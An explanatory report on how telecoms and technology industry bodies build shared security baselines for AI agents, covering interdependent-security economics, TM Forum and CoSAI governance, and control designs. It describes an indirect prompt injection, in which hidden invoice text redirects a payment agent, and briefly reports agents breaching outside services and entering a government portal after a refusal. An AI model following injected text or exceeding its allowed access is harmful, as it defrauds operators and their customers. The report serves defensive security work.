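# How industry bodies build shared security baselines for AI agents

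## Why the security of AI agents depends on more than one company

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by calling tools, reading data and sometimes instructing other agents. An agent with access to a mailbox can send an email, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, update sales records and fill in forms. One company's agent typically runs on a second company's model and uses tools that belong to a third, so a weakness at one company can cause a loss at another.

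For this reason, several industry bodies now write shared baselines for agents, which are minimum sets of security practices that organisations agree on and expect one another to meet. TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of technology companies, have taken up this work, as have government agencies and standards bodies.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, shows how much the firms depend on one another. Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol, started by Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

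### One request across three firms

Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent that pays its suppliers. An employee types an instruction to pay the invoices due this week. The wholesaler's software, which engineers call the harness, sends the instruction to the model developer's servers, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a request to look up unpaid invoices. The harness forwards the request to an accounting service run by a third company, and the service sends back the text of six invoices. The harness adds this text to the model's input, the model returns six payment orders, and the harness carries them out.

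One of the invoices contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the money to a new account because the supplier has supposedly changed banks. No employee sees the instruction, but it enters the model's input with everything else, and the sixth payment goes to a thief.

The thief has used prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model does not separate the two, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all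 the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, so he advises assuming that an attacker can fool the model and limiting the damage.

The model developer can make the attack harder by training the model to rank an operator's instructions above text found in documents, and by running classifiers that flag suspicious input. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are not current. The seventeenfold gap suggests that a developer's choices matter a good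 deal, but even a model that fails once in 200 attempts gives poor protection against someone who can send thousands of invoices, and the developer cannot know which bank account is the right one.

The wholesaler cannot repair the model, but it decides what the agent may do. For example, it could allow payments only to accounts a person has approved. This rule is enforced outside the model, so no wording in an invoice can override it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends several controls of this kind for operators, such as running the agent in a closed environment and granting it the fewest permissions the task needs. The brief also repeats a rule of thumb that the danger is greatest when one agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The paying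 agent needs all three to do its job, so operators find this combination hard to avoid.

The accounting service controls its own servers and could scan incoming invoices for hidden text, but it cannot see how the model will process the text the service returns. If a criminal breaks into the service, every reply it sends can carry an injection, and the wholesaler may see no sign of trouble.

Real products divide control in much the same way. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, lets customers build agents from templates. These agents run only on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use customers will find for an agent, and that customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

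Harm can also reach firms that have no part in the arrangement. OpenAI disclosed that an agent that had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

### Identity and delegated authority

When the payment order reaches the accounting service, the service has to decide whether to honour it. To do so, it needs a verifiable record of which agent is acting and for whom, called an agent identity. It also needs the terms of the delegation, which set out what the wholesaler has authorised the agent to do in its name and within what limits.

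*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes how this could work between companies. The agent presents a token that identifies both itself and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A gateway checks the token against policy and exchanges it for one that works only at the receiving company and grants only the permissions the task needs. The receiving company confirms that nobody has revoked the token, acts on the request and keeps a record. The agent must also prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a thief cannot use a copied credential without the key. Under this scheme, the wholesaler could limit the agent to approved suppliers, and the accounting service could refuse the sixth payment.

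A signature helps only if the recipient can check it, so the sending and receiving companies must adopt compatible methods. At the end of 2025, most had not. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. Six others presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

An agent that follows a thief's instructions still has genuine credentials, so the wholesaler needed limits on what those credentials allowed as well as proof of the agent's identity.

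### Guidance, specifications, standards and laws

The documents that set security baselines vary widely in how binding they are. Guidance is advice, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. An example is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as the first guidance from these five countries specifically on agentic AI.

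A consortium specification is written by a group of companies under the group's own membership rules. It sets out what a product has to do, in enough detail for engineers to build to it and for testers to check conformance, which is a demonstrated match between a product or organisation and the document's requirements. Specifications often put the key verbs in capitals: MUST for an absolute requirement, SHOULD for one that a firm may skip with good reason, and MAY for an option. Strict wording does not give a document authority. King and colleagues use MUST throughout, but their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the engineers who maintain the internet's protocols. Nobody has to follow such drafts, and they expire after six months at most.

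A formal standard comes from a body that governments or a treaty recognise, such as the European institute ETSI, which has published baseline security requirements for AI systems. Firms can usually choose whether to follow a standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes it compulsory. Legislatures and regulators can also impose requirements directly and punish those who break them. Companies can enforce requirements without any law by refusing to deal with firms that don't meet them, as browser makers do with the firms that issue website certificates.

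Each of these documents gives a firm some influence over its partners' conduct, in addition to its own controls. The wholesaler can write its own payment rules, but it has no say in how the accounting service protects its servers. Without a baseline, it would have to negotiate security terms with every supplier and then inspect each one. Public information would be of limited help, since Staufer and colleagues found none on outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents they studied.

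### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use a model that starts from airlines to explain why firms need an agreement even though better protection everywhere would seem to benefit them all. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that does not. In 1988 a bomb checked in at Malta passed through Frankfurt and London before it destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie.

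The model has two identical firms, each of which could lose *L*. If a firm is unprotected, its own weakness causes the loss with probability *p*. An unprotected partner causes the same loss with probability *q*. Protection costs *c* and reduces *p* to zero but does not change *q*. A firm can suffer the loss only once, even if both failures occur.

The table shows one firm's expected cost, assuming a loss of 1,000, a 10% risk from the firm's own weakness, a 30% risk from an unprotected partner, and protection that costs 80.

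| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects** | 80 | 80 + 300 = 380 |
| **Firm does not protect** | 100 | 100 + 270 = 370 |

The 270 is 30% of 1,000 in the 90% of cases where the firm's own weakness has not already caused the loss.

If its partner protects, a firm pays 80 if it also protects and 100 if it doesn't. If its partner doesn't protect, the firm pays 380 if it protects and 370 if it doesn't. Both firms protecting and neither protecting are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. Two unprotected firms can stay that way indefinitely, even though each would pay 80 instead of 370 if both protected, because the first to protect would pay 10 more while saving the other 270.

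Protection is worth less to a firm with a careless partner, because the partner may cause the loss anyway. Suppose protection costs the firm 80 and would otherwise remove an expected loss of 100. If the partner would have caused the harm anyway in 30% of those cases, the benefit falls to 70, which is less than the cost.

The effect of an agreement therefore depends on the price of protection. Below 70, each firm buys protection regardless of what its partner does, so a baseline changes nothing. Between 70 and 100, the firms have a coordination problem. Each will buy protection if it is confident that the other will, and neither then gains by dropping out. Between 100 and 370, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would be better off protected, but each saves money by leaving the other to do it. If protection costs 150, a firm that abandons the agreement cuts its expected cost from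 150 to 100. At that price, firms will not keep to a voluntary agreement without another incentive, such as avoiding a fine or the loss of customers.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest industry associations as coordinators. They write that the International Air Transport Association could have required its members to screen all bags, and that members could have refused transfers from airlines that did not comply. They also consider liability. A firm that had to pay for the harm it passed on would protect itself whenever protection cost less than 400, the sum of both expected losses in this example. But it is hard to prove which firm passed on the harm. Investigators needed months to trace the Lockerbie bomb, and when a theft involves a model, a harness and an accounting service, three companies can blame one another.

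More partners make matters worse in a computer network, where one compromised machine can harm all the rest. With *n* firms, the most that a firm will pay to protect itself when nobody else does is *pL*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. On the same numbers that is 70 for two firms, 24 for five and about 4 for ten. (Kunreuther and Heal assume for computers that *q* is no larger than *p*, since a virus has to infect a machine before it spreads. The example here suits a partner that can relay harm without suffering any, like an accounting service that forwards a poisoned invoice.)

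An association may not need to persuade every firm, though. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to firms that differ from one another and derived conditions for tipping, where protection by some firms gives the others reason to follow.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats security as a matter of degree and examines whose effort determines it. A city wall's strength, for example, may depend on the builders' combined effort (total effort), its height at the lowest point (weakest link), or, if there are several walls, the height of the highest one (best shot). In the weakest-link case, no builder gains by going higher than the lowest section, so each matches the others, and the wall can end up at any of a range of heights. The maximum height depends on the builder with the least to gain relative to cost. When costs differ, reliability falls as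 more builders join, because the group becomes more likely to include one whose costs are very high.

Varian's remedy resembles a baseline. A court sets a level of due care, and a party pays for a failure only if its effort fell short of that level. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim for, which helps them settle on the best of the stable outcomes.

Agent security is only partly a weakest-link problem. A criminal who steals the accounting service's credentials may need no other weakness. But the hidden line in the invoice had to get past the service, the model and the wholesaler's payment rules, and one good control at any of those points would have stopped it. A baseline matters most for the failures that no partner's controls can catch.

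### What the model assumes

Both firms in the example know the risks, and each can count on the other to do what it has agreed. A firm doesn't need to be certain of its partner, however. If protection costs 80, a firm should protect itself as long as it thinks the chance that its partner is really protected is above one in three. If protection costs 95, that chance must be above five in six, so a firm needs much better evidence of compliance to justify expensive measures. Such evidence was scarce at the end of 2025. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that an outside company had tested its agents' defences, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

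The model also assumes that protection works completely, but protection against prompt injection does not. Suppose a firm spends the 80 on a measure that only halves both risks, to 5% and 15%. If both firms adopt it, each expects to lose about 273, compared with 370 if neither does. But a firm that drops out while its partner stays protected expects to lose only 235. Weak measures thus turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, so firms need enforcement to maintain an agreement that would otherwise have sustained itself.

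Real attackers choose their victims. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who goes after the target with the highest expected value, so each company's defences push attacks towards other companies. Companies then spend too much on trying not to be the most attractive target. The paper also argues, by analogy and without a formal proof, that they spend too little on combining the warning signs each of them sees.

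Shared suppliers are another complication. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, applied interdependent security to fleets of agents built on one model. They agree that linked firms invest too little in prevention. They also show that a fault in the common model leaves a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce, and they recommend limiting dependence on any single model. Their numbers are illustrative, but firms do share suppliers in practice. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that incidents at three competing developers involved one outside testing company. If a baseline does not cover shared suppliers, two firms can both meet it in full and still fail together.

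The table also includes only the two firms' losses. Customers and other outsiders lose money in a breach, and *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) adds their losses to the calculation. If outsiders lose as much as the firms do, protection in the worked example is worth up to 740 per firm to society but only 370 to the firms. Two firms bargaining in their own interest would leave out any measure costing between 370 and 740 per firm, even if both kept their agreement.

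## TM Forum's framework for agent interactions in telecoms

Telecoms operators buy much of their software from other companies. When an operator's agent changes a customer's plan, the agent may run on one supplier's model and act on a second supplier's billing system, so the operator is in much the same position as the wholesaler with its invoices. TM Forum's members include both operators and suppliers, and for about 30 years it has written the frameworks they use to connect their systems. In 2025 it started a framework for agent security.

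### From blueprint to guidebook

TM Forum presented the AI-Native Blueprint, its plan for building AI into operators' systems, in June 2025 at DTW Ignite, its annual summit. The work began with four groups, covering agents, data, day-to-day AI operations, and security and governance. TM Forum asked volunteers to join an hour-long call each week from mid-July. It also set a rule that the blueprint should cover capabilities and principles, not solutions.

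By October the plan had three projects. Lupo (2025), who runs TM Forum's AI and data work, wrote in *Want to future-proof your telecom network?* that the security project is meant to secure an agent's communications with other agents, computer systems, devices and people. The other two projects cover how operators obtain and run AI models, and how they prepare data for agents to use.

TM Forum launched all three projects in March 2026 at Mobile World Congress, the industry's trade fair in Barcelona. The launch text, published in TelecomTV's *TM Forum advances AI Native Blueprint* (2026), lists 20 contributing companies but not which projects they contributed to. Nine are operators, such as AT&T, Telstra and China Telecom, and the rest are technology and consulting firms. Google is on the list, but the other two main model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not. According to Dasher's *Securing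 Telecom's Agentic Future* (2026), TM Forum also named the security company Cequence co-chair of the security project.

By the summer, TM Forum had a document on the subject, GB1087, *Agentic Interaction Security in Telecommunications*, which it cites in its account of a demonstration at DTW Ignite 2026. "GB" stands for guidebook.

### What outsiders can read

The public descriptions cover the guidebook's starting point and two of its parts. It starts from version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Lupo says the project is extending to agents. The framework groups the aims of a security programme under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One aim under "protect" is for an organisation to manage the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware, though the organisation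 chooses how to do so.

An agent fits this scheme awkwardly because it is software that acts for a person and may pass part of the task to another agent. An extension therefore has to specify whose permissions the agent has and what the operator should record when one agent hands over to the next. Lupo presents the extension as an adaptation of methods that already work. An operator that already organises its security under NIST's headings could add agents to that programme instead of building a second one.

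The first of the two parts is a set of guardrails, or limits on what agents may do. The second is a common policy language with an ontology, which is an agreed list of concepts and the relations between them. For example, an operator might want a rule that no agent may add a charge without the customer's agreement. Two suppliers' programs can apply that rule the same way only if they use the same definitions of an agent, a charge and an agreement. The ontology would supply those definitions, and the language would express the rule in a form programs can check.

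According to the launch text, the project delivers this "without a human in the loop", which could alarm a customer whose money is at stake. TechAfrica News (2026) more clearly applied the phrase to the policy language, which is meant to work without a person. On that reading, the checks are automatic, but a rule can still require someone's approval before the agent acts.

Neither Lupo nor the launch text lists the guardrails or gives a sample of the language. Only participants can see the drafts and discussions. According to TM Forum's project FAQ, a member that has not joined a project can see only its charter, its patent terms and the names of the companies taking part. Members can join at no extra cost, but a small software supplier outside TM Forum cannot see the draft requirements and so cannot prepare for them, even though an operator's agent may well call its tool.

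### How a project produces a document

Any TM Forum member can propose a project. The project needs at least one service provider and three other companies, which TM Forum describes as "vendors, software companies, etc." The proposers then submit a charter for approval, setting out the scope, planned documents and patent terms. This description dates from when TM Forum called its suite of standards Frameworx, so details may have changed.

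The minimum guarantees that at least one buyer takes part, but it lets suppliers outnumber operators by three to one. Some participants write, others review drafts against their own company's needs, and observers may only follow the project so that they can align their products with it. Sponsors review progress every six weeks, try out early versions in their own organisations and promote the results there.

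TM Forum's project teams approve drafts, and its corporate members approve final standards. A document can circulate under TM Forum's name when only the people who wrote it have approved it. For example, TM Forum (2025) lists a related guide to managing services with agents as "Team Approved" on 10 September 2025 and published five days later. Anyone who wants to rely on GB1087 should check which stage of approval it has reached.

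### Patents and the trial period

A company that helps write a standard may own patents on the methods the standard requires. Once other firms have built products to the standard, switching would be expensive, so the patent owner could demand a high price for a license. TM Forum (2017) addresses this in its patent policy, which requires participants to license such patents and offers four sets of terms.

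| Terms | What the patent owner or contributor must offer |
|---|---|
| RAND, the default | A licence on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, possibly for a fee |
| Royalty-free on RAND terms | A licence without a fee, though other reasonable conditions may apply |
| Forum click-through licence | A licence on a standard form that TM Forum has written |
| Apache 2.0 | An open-source licence, for code that implements an interface |

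The team chooses one before it starts and can change it only by closing the project and submitting a new charter. TM Forum's answers for members include the question of what a team should do if it cannot agree on the terms, but the entry has only a note suggesting a colleague who could answer it.

The board can amend the policy on 60 days' notice, and the version described here dates from November 2017. The guide to managing services is labelled RAND, so RAND terms were still in use in 2025.

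The policy covers only patents that anyone implementing the final standard would necessarily infringe. It excludes other bodies' standards that TM Forum's document only refers to. If a guidebook specifies that operators should use the Model Context Protocol, for example, TM Forum's rules give them no rights over that protocol. Participants must disclose relevant patents they know about, but they don't have to search their employers' files.

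Drafts have separate patent terms. A member that joins a team promises not to use its essential patents against other members who implement and test the draft. The promise lasts 12 months but ends early if the members approve the final standard or the team closes. TM Forum's president can extend it by six months. The promise covers trials but not sales, so a patent owner can charge for commercial use of a draft on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. Companies outside TM Forum get no such promise, but they can obtain a licence once the standard is final.

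A fee could matter more for security standards than for most others. In the two-firm example above, a royalty of 15 would raise the cost of protection from 60 to 75. Above 70, each firm protects itself only if it expects the other to do the same. A policy language that products have to implement could involve more patents than a guidebook of mostly principles, which may involve few.

### Antitrust notices

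Competitors who set technical requirements together must also consider antitrust law, which forbids them from colluding to fix prices or shut out rivals. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, TM Forum files notices with the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission naming the companies that take part in its work.

A private plaintiff who wins a US antitrust case normally receives three times its losses. For conduct within the scope of a notice, a court can award only the actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. The Act also requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits to competition against its harms, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

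The government can still sue, a court can still order the companies to stop, and the limit on damages does not cover conduct outside the notice. The Act specifically excludes from this protection exchanges of information about prices and costs that the joint work does not reasonably require.

Antitrust risk affects how far TM Forum could enforce a baseline. Operators who jointly refused to buy from suppliers that fell short of its GB1087 guidebook would be doing what Kunreuther and Heal suggested for airlines, but a collective boycott is a common ground for an antitrust suit. An operator that writes GB1087 into its own purchasing contracts runs far less risk. If the guidebook becomes binding on suppliers, it will more likely be through separate contracts than through a joint rule.

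### A customer asks for more family data

TM Forum plans to validate the blueprint partly through Catalysts, projects in which member companies build a working demonstration and show it at a TM Forum event. SK Telecom led one Catalyst at DTW Ignite in June 2026, working with three other operators (Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Globe Telecom) and three suppliers (Amdocs, Nagarro and Amazon Web Services). The group's white paper, *The Essential Framework for Telecom Agentic AI* (TM Forum, 2026), works through the case of a family that shares one data allowance.

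Suppose a mother calls her operator because her family has nearly run out of data, and asks who is using the most. Before any agent runs, the operator's software verifies who she is and replaces her phone number with a code that nobody can turn back into the number. It refuses the request if she has not agreed to deal with an AI. It also screens her words for prompt injection.

In an example involving a family data plan, fixed code empties a field called *confirmed_action*, which must hold a value before the system can spend the customer's money. An agent works out what she is asking, searches a catalogue for a suitable tool and calls one that returns each person's usage. The plan has 1,000 MB, of which 300 MB remain. One family member has used 200 MB and another 500 MB. The agent can respond by capping the heavier user at 600 MB, setting an alert for when the family reaches 80% of its allowance,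 or buying more data.

Suppose the customer wants more data. A gate written in ordinary code, with no model, presents the options and fills in the *confirmed_action* field only after she agrees. The agent that carries out orders stops if that field is empty. Cedar, an open-source policy engine from Amazon, then checks the order against her spending limit and recent activity, and independently checks that a confirmation exists. Next, a small program places the order with Amdocs's charging system. This program is the only component with credentials for that system, and it ensures that a repeated request cannot charge her twice. The software logs every decision in a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces. If she never answers, the gate times out and a human takes over the call.

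Like the wholesaler's list of approved accounts, the rule sits outside the model. An attacker's text might change what the model proposes, but it cannot fill in the field. The design is even stricter for simple enquiries. When a customer only asks for a balance, the software leaves out the agent that carries out orders, so nothing in that conversation can change her account.

The team reports that the demonstration took about three seconds, presumably excluding the time a caller needs to listen and answer, and that the agents made no unauthorised changes to the billing system. It does not report how many sessions it ran or describe any attempt to break in. In the team's own example, an error rate of 0.1% across 500,000 sessions a day would mean 500 unauthorised actions daily. Testers would need about 3,000 consecutive sessions without a failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence,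 and even that would be weak evidence that the system could withstand a determined attacker.

The team replies, in effect, that nobody should rely on statistics here. It argues that four separate mechanisms protect the customer's confirmation (the emptied field, the gate, the agent's check and Cedar's), and that all of them would have to fail at once to produce a wrongful charge. This seems too strong. If the speech software mistakes the customer's "no" for a "yes", the gate fills in the field, and the agent's check and Cedar's both pass, so one mistake at the gate defeats the other protections. The gate also protects only her consent, not the quality of the advice. Hidden text in a supplier's product list could lead the model to recommend the most expensive package, and the gate would still ask her to confirm it.

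The TM Forum white paper is also unclear about whether actions that cost nothing need confirmation. In one passage, Cedar requires confirmation for any tool that changes something, but in the worked example only the purchase needs it, which would allow the agent to cap a teenager's data without asking anyone. The paper's headline figure, that agents are 200 times cheaper than a person, is also higher than its own estimates support. It estimates that a person handles such a request for $7 to $9 and puts the agents' cost at 4.8 cents in one place and 6.2 cents in another, which makes the agents about 110 to 190 times cheaper.

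TM Forum's article about the Catalyst cites the GB1087 guidebook, but the white paper does not list it as a reference. The demonstration is decent evidence that engineers can build this kind of control, but much weaker evidence that GB1087 sets the right requirements or that a product can conform to them.

### Instructions that travel with a tool

The Catalyst's proposal for a new standard deals more directly with dependence between companies. TM Forum already publishes standard interfaces that let one supplier's program call another's. These specify how to call a function, but not when an agent may call it or on whose authority. The company that built a charging system knows which of its functions are dangerous, but the operator's agent gets only each function's name and a list of inputs.

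The team proposes that each component carry a section called *agenticCapabilities*. For every function open to agents, the supplier would describe its purpose, its input and output formats, and when agents must not use it. The supplier would also name the policy that governs calls and list the kinds of agent that may make them. The team has submitted the proposal to the TM Forum group that maintains the architecture, but the group had not adopted it when the white paper came out.

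Software would then turn the declaration into a working tool. It checks the format, makes the tool searchable, and pauses for human review if the function is marked as requiring approval. It then sends a small share of traffic to the new tool and withdraws the tool if errors, delays or refusals increase. The team took about 48 hours to add a tool this way, compared with its estimate of three to six months for custom work.

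Connecting tools faster improves security if every tool comes with its limits attached, but it also means operators will connect more tools from more companies. The automatic checks would be more likely to catch a badly written tool than a malicious one, which could behave perfectly during the trial. If suppliers set the approval mark themselves, a careless supplier could exempt its own tool from review.

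### Identity and evidence between companies

The family-data case takes place inside one operator, but two other Catalysts at the same summit dealt with agents that work across organisations. One, on "zero-trust" agents, assumes that no agent should be trusted merely because it is already inside the network. TM Forum describes a model with four parts: identity, so that only approved agents can operate; policy, which limits their actions; observability, which lets the operator monitor them; and evidence, which records critical decisions for auditors. The team demonstrated the checks live. Catalysts produce new drafts for TM Forum as well as testing old ones, and this team is drafting three further documents, including one on governing agents' policies and autonomy and another on connections between agents.

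The other project concerns handoffs, in which one agent passes a task to another. According to TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust*, no consistent trail of evidence survives a handoff. In the wholesaler's case, a trail that continued from one company's agent to the next would help an investigator find where the instruction to pay the thief came in. That would make liability, which Kunreuther and Heal considered as a remedy, easier to apply.

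Both projects won awards at the summit. Teams enter Catalysts to show customers and colleagues that something works, and they have little reason to look for ways to break it at a trade fair. These designs still need a test like the public hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues described.

### Calls for limits and proof

In September 2026 TM Forum urged operators moving AI into live use to limit their agents' authority and verify what the agents do, Daws (2026) reported in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*. By November its theme was proof, and Pearce (2026) asked in *Autonomous networks are one thing* how much freedom an operator can safely give an agent if the operator cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Pearce cited the recent case of an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal had refused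 its first request.

These calls are not binding, but TM Forum is preparing something firmer. It has signed a multi-year agreement with Accenture to create a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. A certificate could provide evidence that a partner has protected itself, which the two-firm example lacked. The strength of that evidence depends on what the assessors examine, since they would learn more by sending a forged instruction to a company's agents than by reading its policies. The certificate's name suggests a review of policies, though the design may yet include both methods.

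### Parallel work at GSMA and NGMN

Two other telecoms bodies are working on the same problems. GSMA, the association of mobile operators, has a group on agent security that is writing a playbook for threat modelling, which means listing how an attacker might abuse a system. In *Agentic AI in Telecom*, GSMA promises reusable templates for risks such as adversarial agent injection. A second group is designing the protocols and data formats for a marketplace where telecoms agents from different companies can work together.

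GSMA and TM Forum have agreed to cooperate more closely. *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality*, by Powell of GSMA and Tiller of TM Forum, assigns GSMA the work on training and testing AI models for telecoms, and TM Forum the work on frameworks, standards and uses. It doesn't assign agent security to either body, and both have a group on it. A threat playbook and a guidebook of controls could complement each other well, since the playbook would describe the threats the controls have to stop. But if the two bodies define an agent or its permissions differently, a supplier that sells to members of both may have to meet two baselines.

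Powell and Tiller also report that only 16% of operators' AI deployments so far concern the network, although networks account for 34% of operating costs. Most of the rest serve customers or internal departments, so for now the family-data case is closer to common practice than an agent that reconfigures a radio mast.

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), calls for secure identity and auditable execution, among other things, for future agents that run networks. It also asks standards bodies, suppliers and operators to agree on common trust mechanisms. NGMN wants every agent to have a provable identity that stays the same throughout its life, so that its record of past conduct stays attached to it.

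In an email interview published as Fierce Network's *NGMN*, two leaders of that project, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, discussed when an identity scheme becomes essential. They think an operator can try out a single agent without one, but needs one once several agents work together on a live network, because otherwise unapproved agents could act without anyone being able to trace them. They do not expect agents to disrupt roaming or calls between networks, which rely on interfaces that the industry standardised long ago. Repair time, however, depends on the slower operator, as in Varian's weakest-link case. If a fault affects a call between two operators, and one fixes its side in seconds with agents while the other sends an engineer, the customer waits for the engineer.

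Fierce Network also asked whether any operator uses agent identities on a live network. Reindl and Klas answered that NGMN does not know how far operators have adopted them, and pointed to TM Forum, where companies are exploring the subject. A supplier deciding whether to build agent identity into its products therefore has to guess what its partners will do, like a firm in the two-firm example, and NGMN cannot tell it how likely they are to adopt agent identities.

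## How the Coalition for Secure AI drafts and approves guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) drafts its guidance publicly on GitHub, a website where people develop code and documents together. A small supplier that cannot see TM Forum's draft guidebook can read CoSAI's drafts and propose changes without paying. But the companies that fund CoSAI hold most of the votes on what it publishes.

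### Sponsors and workstreams

CoSAI launched on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a conference on national security. It is an Open Project of OASIS, a standards body that hosts these projects and sets their rules. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI, an OASIS Open Project* (2024) lists 14 founding sponsors. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal joined as Premier Sponsors, and the other eight include Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI. The three main model developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were thus all founding sponsors of CoSAI, but of the three, only Google contributed to TM Forum's blueprint.

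A year later, CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations and 11 Premier Sponsors, including the security firms Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler (CoSAI, 2025). Sponsors pay annual dues based on their number of employees, according to the OASIS Open Projects handbook.

Volunteers draft guidance in the four workstreams described in CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. One covers the software supply chain, including how a company can check that nobody has tampered with a model since its developer released it. Another advises defenders on where to invest as attackers start using AI. A third writes checklists for managing AI risk, and the last develops secure designs for agents.

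### Who votes

The governing board decides which workstreams exist and approves official documents. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member. Below the board, a technical steering committee plans and oversees the workstreams' output. In August 2024, the board approved a governance text that sets out the committee's seats and procedures, and it amended the text in October 2025 (CoSAI, 2024).

Premier and founding sponsors may each name one member of the steering committee. Any other sponsor gets a board vote but no automatic committee seat, although CoSAI tells prospective sponsors on its website that they can be represented on both. The board also appoints non-sponsor members by consensus, with a minimum of two and a maximum of one per workstream. The text still gives the maximum as three, based on a count of only three workstreams.

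No legal entity may hold more than one voting seat on the committee. The limit does not cover corporate groups, so its wording would allow a parent company and its subsidiary to each hold a seat if both qualified. The committee also sends one voting member to the board. That member must come from a non-sponsor seat so that no organisation has two board votes.

Committee members lose their vote if they miss two meetings in a row without sending an alternate or warning the chair. To regain it, they must request it and then attend two consecutive meetings. Lapsed votes lower the number needed for approval, because the committee approves documents by full majority, which OASIS defines as more than half of everyone entitled to vote. If a member who is still entitled to vote doesn't, the effect is the same as voting no. Based on the sponsor lists of 2024 and 2025, up to 20 sponsors could have claimed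 a seat. With three outsiders, that would make 23 votes, and a document would need 12 to pass. If five members let their votes lapse, it would need only 10.

### From first draft to release

Anyone may comment on a draft, but people who want to add text must first sign an agreement that licenses their contribution for others to use. If they represent a company, the company must sign one too. CoSAI lets contributors write with AI tools as long as they disclose it and human experts review the result.

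| Stage | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Major change to a draft | Workstream contributors | Lazy consensus: the change passes if nobody objects. Authors should allow at least seven working days for comments |
| Finished document | Workstream contributors | The workstream's leads secure agreement; lazy consensus no longer applies |
| Review | Steering committee and board together | Five days |
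| Technical approval | Steering committee | Full majority vote |
| Release | Governing board | Consensus call of three to five days, though a member can ask for a vote |

Lazy consensus lets drafts advance by treating silence as agreement, but people may be silent because they had no time to read a 35-page paper.

OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) require the board to give all contributors 14 days' notice before it starts a vote or consensus call on a release. The board cannot delegate the approval to the steering committee. The five-day review can take place during the notice period, so the quickest possible release takes 17 days from notice to approval.

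CoSAI may not always have followed this order. Its steering committee approved a set of principles for agents on 14 July 2025, and CoSAI announced them two days later, too soon for a three-day board call in between. The board may have agreed in advance, or the procedure may have been less strict before the October amendment.

### Patents and the route to a formal standard

OASIS asks contributors to promise not to enforce the relevant patents, whereas TM Forum's default terms let a patent owner charge a fee. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules (29 June 2021)* (2021), a contributor's promise covers any patent that people would necessarily infringe by using the contribution. A company with a seat on the board makes the promise for the whole specification, including the parts that others wrote. A contributor or board company can withdraw its promise from anyone who accuses it of infringing a patent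 through its contribution.

The promise applies only to a Project Specification, a status that requires a stricter board vote than an ordinary release. It doesn't cover CoSAI's 2026 papers on agent identity and shared responsibility because they are outside the standards track. The lack of coverage hardly matters for advice on dividing up responsibilities, but it could matter for the identity paper if companies build products around its credentials. The Apache 2.0 licence that CoSAI uses for contributions does include some patent rights.

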